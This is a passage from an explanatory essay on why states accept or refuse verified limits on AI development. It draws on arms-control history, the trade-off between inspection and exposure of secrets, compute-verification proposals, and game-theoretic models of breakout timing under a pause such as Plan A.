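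As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.1, k 0.19, S 1, N 8 and P 3. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.19 = 0.26, and the left side reaches 0.26 when τ is about 0.21. The monitoring state must therefore be able to detect about one failed attempt in five. This minimum rises if the arming state can arm faster or if the weapons would change the balance more. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban because a few hidden weapons change the balance less.

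If the monitoring state's own intelligence provides the minimum information the deal requires, a closed deal, with no inspections, is enough. If not, the arming state has to open itself to monitoring, and the monitoring state must also not learn so much from inspections that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

In the example, everything in dispute is worth 10 over time. The arming state could always expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth about 3.3 to it, so the deal must give it at least that much. That leaves at most 6.7 for the monitoring state. If the inspectors' knowledge would make a conflict worth more than 6.7 to the monitoring state, no division can satisfy both sides.

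| Inspections | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | Value of conflict to the monitoring state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5 | Too little detection |
| Light | 15% | 5.5 | Too little detection |
| Thorough | 50% | 7.5 | Too dangerous for the arming state |
| Thorough, with other secrets shielded | 50% | 6 | A deal is possible |

If only the first three options are available, there is no deal. In general, a deal that needs inspections is possible only if the minimum transparency that deters cheating is no greater than the maximum that is safe. A range of inspection levels will satisfy both sides when inspections reveal little besides compliance, but no level works when they reveal a lot, even though both states would gain from the limit itself. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that much the same holds when both states can arm and each monitors the other.

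### When inspections reveal nothing else

In this model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful besides compliance, however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose the arming state could quickly build a decisive weapon and its rival would be slow to respond. Without a deal, it builds the weapon and the rival responds slowly. If it cheats on a deal with perfect inspections, the rival finds out immediately but responds just as slowly. Cheating therefore gets the arming state no more than it would have had without a deal, while keeping the deal saves both sides the cost of arming. Because the arming state is better off with the deal, inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating.

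This is a problem for explanations that rest on relative gains alone, because the result depends on whether the deal saves anything, not on how the two states divide the saving. If the arming state thinks its rival is gaining too much, the rival can concede more of what is in dispute. Even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it using as few resources as possible. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an equal split satisfied both parties whenever neither counted the other's gain as fully its own loss.

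The model assumes the loser can be compensated, which may not be true when a decisive lead in AI is at stake. In the model, two states divide a fixed total that they can split in any proportion, and arming only changes the shares and wastes resources. But a state leading in AI may expect superintelligence to bring new wealth or permanent security, and its rival may have nothing to offer that is worth as much. The compensation also has to continue. In the model, the arming state can go back to arming if its rival stops making concessions. An AI leader that paused while its rival caught up could not resume the race from the same position, so it might have no way to enforce the concessions it had accepted.

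This weakens the result for AI, but it doesn't restore the relative-gains explanation, because a leader that expects a lasting monopoly may refuse even with r = 0, as in the earlier example. The result also leaves out the cost of inspections, which made Gan's countries refuse. Coe and Vaynman think this cost is usually negligible next to the cost of arming.

### The historical evidence

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is a test case for thorough inspections that are both necessary and dangerous. The United States had good reason to want them. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute. It also still had the people who could restart the work. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to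 overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

In Iraq, weapons inspectors and coup plotters were interested in the same buildings. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and organised his protection. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

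Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing inspectors is poor evidence of cheating when the inspectors could do other damage. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States wanted Saddam gone and may never have offered him a deal he could survive.

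The arms talks between the world wars test whether the theory explains which weapons states limit. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The naval treaties didn't provide for inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Land and air forces were harder to watch. Conscription gave France a large reserve of men to call up, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones.

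Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces too. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain didn't want inspectors at home. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, a risk it could accept only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

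The British case doesn't quite match the model, because some of the harm would have come from an ally losing confidence, and the model includes only what a rival could exploit. The case does show that a government may worry more about what inspectors would reveal than about the limit itself. Another explanation is that the powers tried to limit weapons mainly useful for attack. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the records, where each government argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

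The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are a test of whether safer inspections make a deal possible. Satellites couldn't reliably track these missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would use the visits to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could look for stealth and radar technology in American factories. Some of them called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant.

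In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. But the Soviet factory made both of the look-alike missiles mentioned earlier, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory's exit that could check the size of a missile's second stage through its closed canister. This distinguished the two types and revealed little else about the SS-25. The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the two governments signed the treaty in 1987. In the model's terms, the scanner kept detection above the minimum while reducing what the inspectors learned.

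Soviet politics had also changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, political leaders around him concluded that inspections would embarrass the Soviet military more than weaken it. When the head of the General Staff objected in August 1986 that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, the Politburo outvoted him. Leaders who already wanted a treaty may have been more willing to believe that inspections were safe. The two sides reached a deal once both thought the trade-off was milder, but it's hard to tell how much the scanner contributed.

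The other way to reach a deal is to make inspections unnecessary, and Coe and Vaynman test this by comparing two negotiations over long-range forces. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check, but the proposal failed. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a similar agreement in 1972 without on-site inspections, because each side could now monitor the other by satellite. The agreement limited silos and submarines instead of missiles, since satellites could count only the launchers.

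But the Soviet Union also had fewer weapons in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Concern about relative gains would also explain both outcomes, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Antarctica gives clearer evidence that the Soviet Union did not oppose inspection on principle. In 1959 it agreed to on-site inspections there, where it had few military secrets to protect, while rejecting them at home.

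The arms races in which this trade-off appeared account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it.

### Why shared civilian and military use makes it worse

How severe the trade-off is for AI depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much checking a limit on the technology needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector is likely to see.

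| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone", because a limit there needs intrusive inspections, which reveal too much. Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems, which is manageable on its own. It's hard to tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one, but the technology has few other uses, so inspectors see little that is unrelated to it.

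Daley uses Vaynman and Volpe's work to place large AI training clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Like a fermenter that could make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, a cluster can do permitted and forbidden work in the same place. Its chips can switch quickly between serving a company's customers, designing drugs and analysing intelligence, which at first makes AI look like a clear case for the dead zone. But clusters are also large installations that are hard to hide, like missile silos.

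A cap on the size of every training run would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, because inspectors would only have to measure size, rather than tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the interwar talks, where a ban on all motorised vehicles would have been easier to verify than a limit on tanks but might have done too much damage to the civilian economy. A cap on training has the same drawback, because it would stop useful civilian projects along with dangerous ones. It also wouldn't reduce integration, since inspectors would still have to monitor clusters that companies and governments use for other work.

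### What an inspector of a data centre could learn

To check whether a training run stayed under a cap, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. It might also ask for network traffic and details of the training. Daley points out that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading developer organises its training. A rival could use this information to catch up or to plan sabotage.

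Satellites can't replace inspectors in an AI deal as easily as they did in SALT I. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A closed deal might be enough to limit the building of very large data centres, but it would hardly be enough to limit research or what an existing data centre trains, because satellites can't show what the chips inside are computing.

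Another way to protect secrets is to let a third party do the inspecting and report only whether each side complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off altogether if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out. They might not trust it to do so, because spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have its technical body give the United States and China everything it received or produced, including monitoring data and inspection results, so that each could judge compliance without relying on the body's verdict. But each would also learn whatever the inspections revealed about the other, and a government worried about exposure would want to prevent that.

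### Daley's feedback loop

Sensors and automated analysis can do work that once required people inside the building, but Daley argues that better technology can also make disclosure more dangerous. A series of reports that cover only whether a laboratory complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. Records of when chips were unavailable could reveal how reliable a country's compute is. A rival could combine these with data on electricity use, hiring, publications and shipments to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government deciding what to disclose has to guess what future systems could extract from them.

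This creates a feedback loop. A government that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Better analysis restores some of the rival's confidence, but it also makes it harder for the inspected government to know what else the rival is learning. That government assumes the worst and restricts access further, while the rival demands more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand even stricter checks.

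Better analysis can raise or lower the total exposure of secrets, because inspectors need fewer records but each record reveals more. Suppose inspectors need 100 records to reach the minimum level of detection, and each record exposes 1 unit of useful secrets. If better analysis cuts the number needed to 25 but each record then exposes 3 units, total exposure falls from 100 to 75. If each exposes 6, it rises to 150. Daley doesn't measure either effect. Better satellites made agreements easier during the Cold War, but they mostly reduced the need for inspectors, whereas AI would also help a rival learn more from whatever inspectors brought back.

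Refusing inspections also protects less than it seems to, because a rival can already apply the same analysis to satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. An agreement would expose only what inspections reveal beyond those sources.

### Checking compliance without seeing the secrets

Daley mainly proposes that monitoring should be filterable, meaning that the inspected side can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore what they don't need. The missile scanner came close to this because it was built to check only one thing. Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone could do the same for AI clusters against a hostile state.

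Researchers have proposed many parts of such a system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the AI chips
- taps on the network that connects the chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
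- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A full version of any one layer of verification could in principle verify compliance alone, but if several are combined, none has to be perfect. Two independent layers that each catch 40 per cent of violations together catch 64 per cent. Combining layers could therefore let the parties avoid the most intrusive version of each, although every extra layer might also leak secrets.

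The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they depend on whether staff are willing to report a violation or able to lie about one. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The hardware mechanism most like the missile scanner is a chip that uses a secret key to sign a statement about the code it ran. A verifier can check the signature to confirm that the code was approved, without seeing the model or its data. Some AI chips already have such features, which cloud customers use to protect their data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A government would also have to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip, which would be hard if the designer is in the rival country.

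Two recent designs try to avoid that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, giving inspectors evidence to check later. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes tapping the network and then rerunning a random sample of the recorded work. The inspected party and the verifier would each supply computers it trusted, and they would compare the results. The inspected party would have to commit to its records before learning which ones would be checked. Because the records would contain business secrets and customers' data, the system would be cut off from outside networks and its memory wiped. Neither design has been used between rival states.

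A more ambitious solution is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that it had obeyed a rule while keeping its model secret. But Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose a method that needs less computation, in which the operator commits to a record of the computation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. However, they designed it for customers who want to know whether a cloud service ran the model they asked for, which is much easier than checking a state that wants to hide a training run.

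*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that there are theoretical limits on how quickly anyone can verify certain kinds of computation, even when privacy doesn't matter. A proof also covers only declared computation, so it can't rule out another data centre elsewhere.

Daley describes recent work that measured how much information verification leaked in six narrow tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. The work doesn't show how much a rival state could learn by asking thousands of questions over several years and combining the answers with its own intelligence.

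The checks that are ready now tend to be the more intrusive ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same review cites a judgement that the highest levels of assurance, meant to detect active deception, aren't yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on the narrower problem of checking where exported chips are and who uses them. Even there, it describes a live video tour of a data centre as relatively invasive.

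Governments can work on less intrusive inspection methods before they have an agreement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now could reduce both its cost and the security concerns about it. The missile treaty is an encouraging precedent. In late 1983, after the first round of talks had broken down, the American defence department asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory exits, and the laboratory built a full-scale site to test them. Four years later the technology was ready for the treaty. A government that objects to AI inspections only because of its secrets has good reason to fund similar work. If it turns down well-tested methods that would protect those secrets, it probably has another reason for refusing.

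## Secret advances and the time left to respond

A government that thinks its secrets are safe may still refuse an agreement because it expects to catch cheating too late to respond. Gan recounts that when American officials assessed in 1989 how to verify limits on long-range missiles, they distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

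The danger is breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond agreed limits that the other side cannot answer in time. A party's response window is the time it has to answer before its rival's advance becomes decisive. Suppose a rival needs 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, inspectors take 7 months to notice, and the party needs another 2 to restart its own programme. The party then responds with 3 months to spare. If the rival needs only 8 months, the response comes a month too late.

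### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original lead because the follower relies heavily on learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, but near the end the follower depends on its own research, which is much slower.

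If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. When u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Without diffusion, it takes exactly as long as the lead. A leader whose rival mostly copies therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

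During an agreed pause, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, that research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the countries stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to close it. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but a year later the follower could catch up before they detected it.

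### What deterrence costs

Gan combines this shrinking window with a game between the two governments. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and loses both in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both make the same choice, each expects half of the control, so the payoff when both pause is C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives T = 3.2 for advancing while the rival pauses, R = 1.0 when both advance and S = 0.6 for pausing while the rival advances, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

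Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month. Over a window of w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts and both get R. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

which is the same as

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of timely detection. This chance is the same for any window length, but halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to achieve it.

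Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than it gains from restraint, C − R = 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the window is 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its cost is high enough that both countries would rather race.

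A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a defence ministry may want better odds. The most monitoring that both countries will pay for gives about a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time at the start of the pause. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from restraint. Governments that insist on near-certain detection will therefore reject an agreement that governments content with deterrence would sign.

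The date also moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

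The pause in the example lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when the time left before the planned restart becomes shorter than the catch-up time. A breakout after that could not succeed before the leader restarted.

Safety research helps because it makes restraint more valuable without making breakout easier. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research and lets inspectors check that it does. Applying the same cut to the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

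### Unequal stakes and near equals

A country that expects to do well in a race will spend less to avoid one. If the leader values the race at 1.3 instead of 1, and nothing else in the game changes, its gain from restraint falls to 1.2. This lowers the most it will spend on monitoring, and the agreement ends around month 12.

In another version of Gan's model, the leader would win 55 per cent of strategic control in a race instead of half. The agreement then ends at month 10.8, but the follower is the one that abandons it. A pause in this model preserves the shares of control that the countries would have had in a race, so a leader with a larger share has more to lose in a catastrophe. The follower has less to lose, and its gain from restraint falls to 1.44. Cheating tempts it more because a successful breakout would still give it complete control.

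Agreements are also harder between countries that are nearly equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so there would be no agreement at the baseline cost, although there could be one at half that cost. If the two countries had the same capabilities, either would pull ahead as soon as it cheated, and the prospects for an agreement would depend on how large a lead was decisive. If six months was enough, the agreement could never start, but if it took 12 months, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

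### Adding rivalry to the game

In Gan's model, each government cares only about its own payoff. Adding the relative-gains weight r takes only a little arithmetic. Each government then subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own.

Mutual restraint becomes worth 2.5(1 − r) and a race 1.0(1 − r), because both countries get the same payoff in each case. An undetected breakout is worth 3.2 − 0.6r to the country that makes it, because the victim gets only 0.6. Both countries also pay the same for monitoring, so each subtracts r times its rival's bill from its own. Every term in the decision to sign is therefore multiplied by 1 − r, and the most each country will pay for monitoring is still 1.5.

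The temptation to cheat does change. The critical window becomes

18 × ln[(2.2 + 0.4r) / (1.5(1 − r))]

where 18 is the monitoring cost of 27 divided by the gain of 1.5.

| r | Chance of a timely catch needed | Critical window (months) | Agreement lasts until about month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 47% | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20.9 | Never starts |

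The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so no agreement is possible once r exceeds about 0.22. If breakout were impossible, these two governments would accept the deal at any r below 1, because they gain equally from it. Modest rivalry is an obstacle here only because it magnifies a real danger of cheating. A government with an r of 0.2 could truthfully describe its objection entirely in terms of breakout, even though a less competitive government in the same position would have signed.

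Halving the cost of monitoring would make up for much of this. The limit on r would rise to about 0.57, and two governments with an r of 0.5 could keep the agreement until about month 5.

Rivalry also makes retaliation more credible. At r = 0.5, waiting while the rival advances is worth −1.0 to the victim and restarting the race is worth 0.5, so the victim would clearly restart. This doesn't help in Gan's baseline, where restarting was already the better choice. The payoffs already include a large value for strategic control, so r should cover only what a government dislikes about its rival's gains beyond the loss of that control.

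### How much depends on the assumptions

The dates are far less certain than their decimal places suggest. Gan chose the values of survival, control and the monitoring cost, and he says no evidence guides the first two. The monitoring cost also leaves out the harm from exposed secrets. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, only 1.0 of the gain would remain to offset the monitoring cost. The critical window would then lengthen to 10.3 months, and the agreement would end just before month 6.

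Another assumption is that a breakout succeeds once the follower catches up with the paused leader. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would be overtaken. But its research is so much faster that, after restarting, it would regain the lead and be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Catching up is therefore decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for instance in a war. Roussel and colleagues treat how quickly winning brings a military advantage as part of what makes a race dangerous, but they assume a value for it too.

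The game's risks are also milder than those in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of his model. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the full 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. A leader facing those odds would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear getting caught. After about six months, safety research has reduced the risk of a race enough to make the leader's threat to restart it believable. Under these risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

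If unchecked development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to punish violations would be believable from the start. But countries would gain less by avoiding a race, and the agreement would fail almost immediately at the baseline cost. Greater danger makes countries more willing to make sacrifices for a pause, but it can also make them unwilling to punish whoever breaks it.

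### Plan A's answer to breakout

Gan's test case is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement is meant to work without trust. The two countries would audit each other's data centres, jointly control the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. In the early 2030s they would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They would then pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making more advanced AI safe. The post suggests that China might agree because it would otherwise expect to lose the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

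The pause is due to last five years, far longer than the agreement in Gan's baseline. Plan A's supporters think a secret programme could not gain a decisive advantage in that time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain such an advantage.

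Gan's follower needs only a year, largely because its task is easier. It has to catch up with a rival that isn't advancing, and it can learn from that rival's work. The hidden project in Plan A has to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and then use it to gain dominance. A government that would feel beaten as soon as its rival caught up should plan for a window of about a year, like Gan's, but one that worries only about superintelligence can tolerate much slower detection.

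The decade also applies only to hidden chips, and a country might instead expel the auditors and use all its chips. Tom Davidson, in a criticism included in the project's suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, calls the computing power built up under the agreement "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, countries could quickly redirect those chips to the research that the agreement had held back. The growth in compute that shortens Gan's window would also make an open collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

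One possibility raised in the suggestions is to limit compute more and algorithms less, which would be easier to enforce. In Gan's equations, freezing compute from the start of the pause would raise the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15 and keep it there until the pause ended. Freezing it would also leave fewer chips for ordinary customers, so the two countries would give up some of the economic growth that Plan A promises them.

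Another remedy is to make the growth reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, describes kill switches that would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. The countries could also build them abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war. Destroying the data centres would remove the extra chips that make a late breakout so fast. But a government might fear a rival's control of the kill switch about as much as it fears breakout.

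According to the same summary, verification would add only about 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so money would probably not be the obstacle. In Gan's baseline, however, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from restraint at the start. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has built such a system at full scale.

### Whether the threat of retaliation is enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more confident that verification would hold an agreement together. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, they propose adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. Cheats would have to tamper with these devices or secretly stockpile ordinary chips. Inspectors would oversee the factories, track chips through the supply chain and test random samples. If they tested one device in a thousand,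 they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices through sampling alone. Intelligence agencies would also be looking for cheating.

Aarne and Petrie conclude from a formal analysis that agreements of this kind could be stable given reasonable parameters, though they acknowledge that the analysis simplifies both actions and outcomes. For much of the design, they assume that the threat of retaliation can deter any attack the others can detect. Gan's game shows that this requires the victim to detect the attack early enough and to prefer retaliating to waiting. Devices that block forbidden work could help the victim detect an attack in time, because a cheat would lose months getting around them.

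Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly to Plan A. He argues that monitoring can help show that a country has broken a rule, but can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He also disputes that the plan needs no trust, because each side would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people settling disputes, among other things.

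The first objection is the stronger one. Gan's agreement works only if both countries find it worthwhile at every review, and even perfect monitoring wouldn't guarantee that. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout his game. If each government expects the other to race, both will race even if they sign the agreement and pay the inspectors. Dependence on trust is a matter of degree, since a declaration that inspectors can partly check requires less trust than one they can't check at all.

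Delayed or unreliable information can keep parties racing even when they would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share the risk of an AI disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each carries on while waiting for the others to give up.

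### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Each side also learns from checks how far the other has got, which can change how much risk it takes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

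States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard has little hope and the leader has room to be careful, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage raises the chance of victory. In most cases public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own, but it becomes more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory and hostility is high.

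In the limiting case where the faster state always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a rival's safe win is for a state, with 1 being as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety, while a lead of 0.45 reduces safety to 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have prevented some of that build-up, but uncertainty doesn't explain the later missiles very well, because the United States had more than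 1,000 by 1965, long after it knew it was ahead.

The space race illustrates the opposite danger. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were close and that America was behind, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

These findings apply most directly to transparency without limits on AI development, such as an arrangement in which each country reports its training runs but remains free to race, because the model contains no agreement to hold back. During a verified pause, two countries that discovered they were level would have fewer opportunities to act on it. If the pause collapsed, however, each would start racing with a better idea of how close the other was. Near equals that think the race is decisive therefore have a reason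 to hesitate over inspections, in addition to the short time they already have to respond.

### How an agreement ends

Governments may also refuse an agreement because they can't see how they would get out of it. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. They mainly explain how a single state can leave. Astral Codex Ten treats collapse as the main risk of a long AI agreement, pointing out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after the two governments had been at odds over Ukraine for years.

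Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because signatories would need to respond if a country outside the treaty began building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

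A state that worries about outsiders will want to leave the agreement quickly, but the states it leaves behind will want as much warning as possible. Notice gives them more time to respond only if the departing state keeps to the limits until it leaves, and a state planning a breakout wouldn't give notice at all. But Finke argues that a state is more likely to cheat if it can't leave legally. An easier exit might therefore replace some secret advances with open ones, which are much easier to respond to.

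A fixed end date has similar advantages and drawbacks. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, an 18-month pause would end just before the agreement stopped being worthwhile. But developers who expected the pause to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race. Renewing it wouldn't restore the original 12-month window, because the data centres built during the first pause would still be there. A second agreement would need faster detection, cheaper monitoring or a compute limit from its first day.

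## Spite: paying to keep a rival from gaining

The objections so far all start from a harm that a government expects, such as losing its secrets or being attacked by a stronger rival. A government could also refuse an agreement out of spite, which means making itself worse off in order to leave its rival worse off, without expecting any later benefit.

### Telling spite from similar motives

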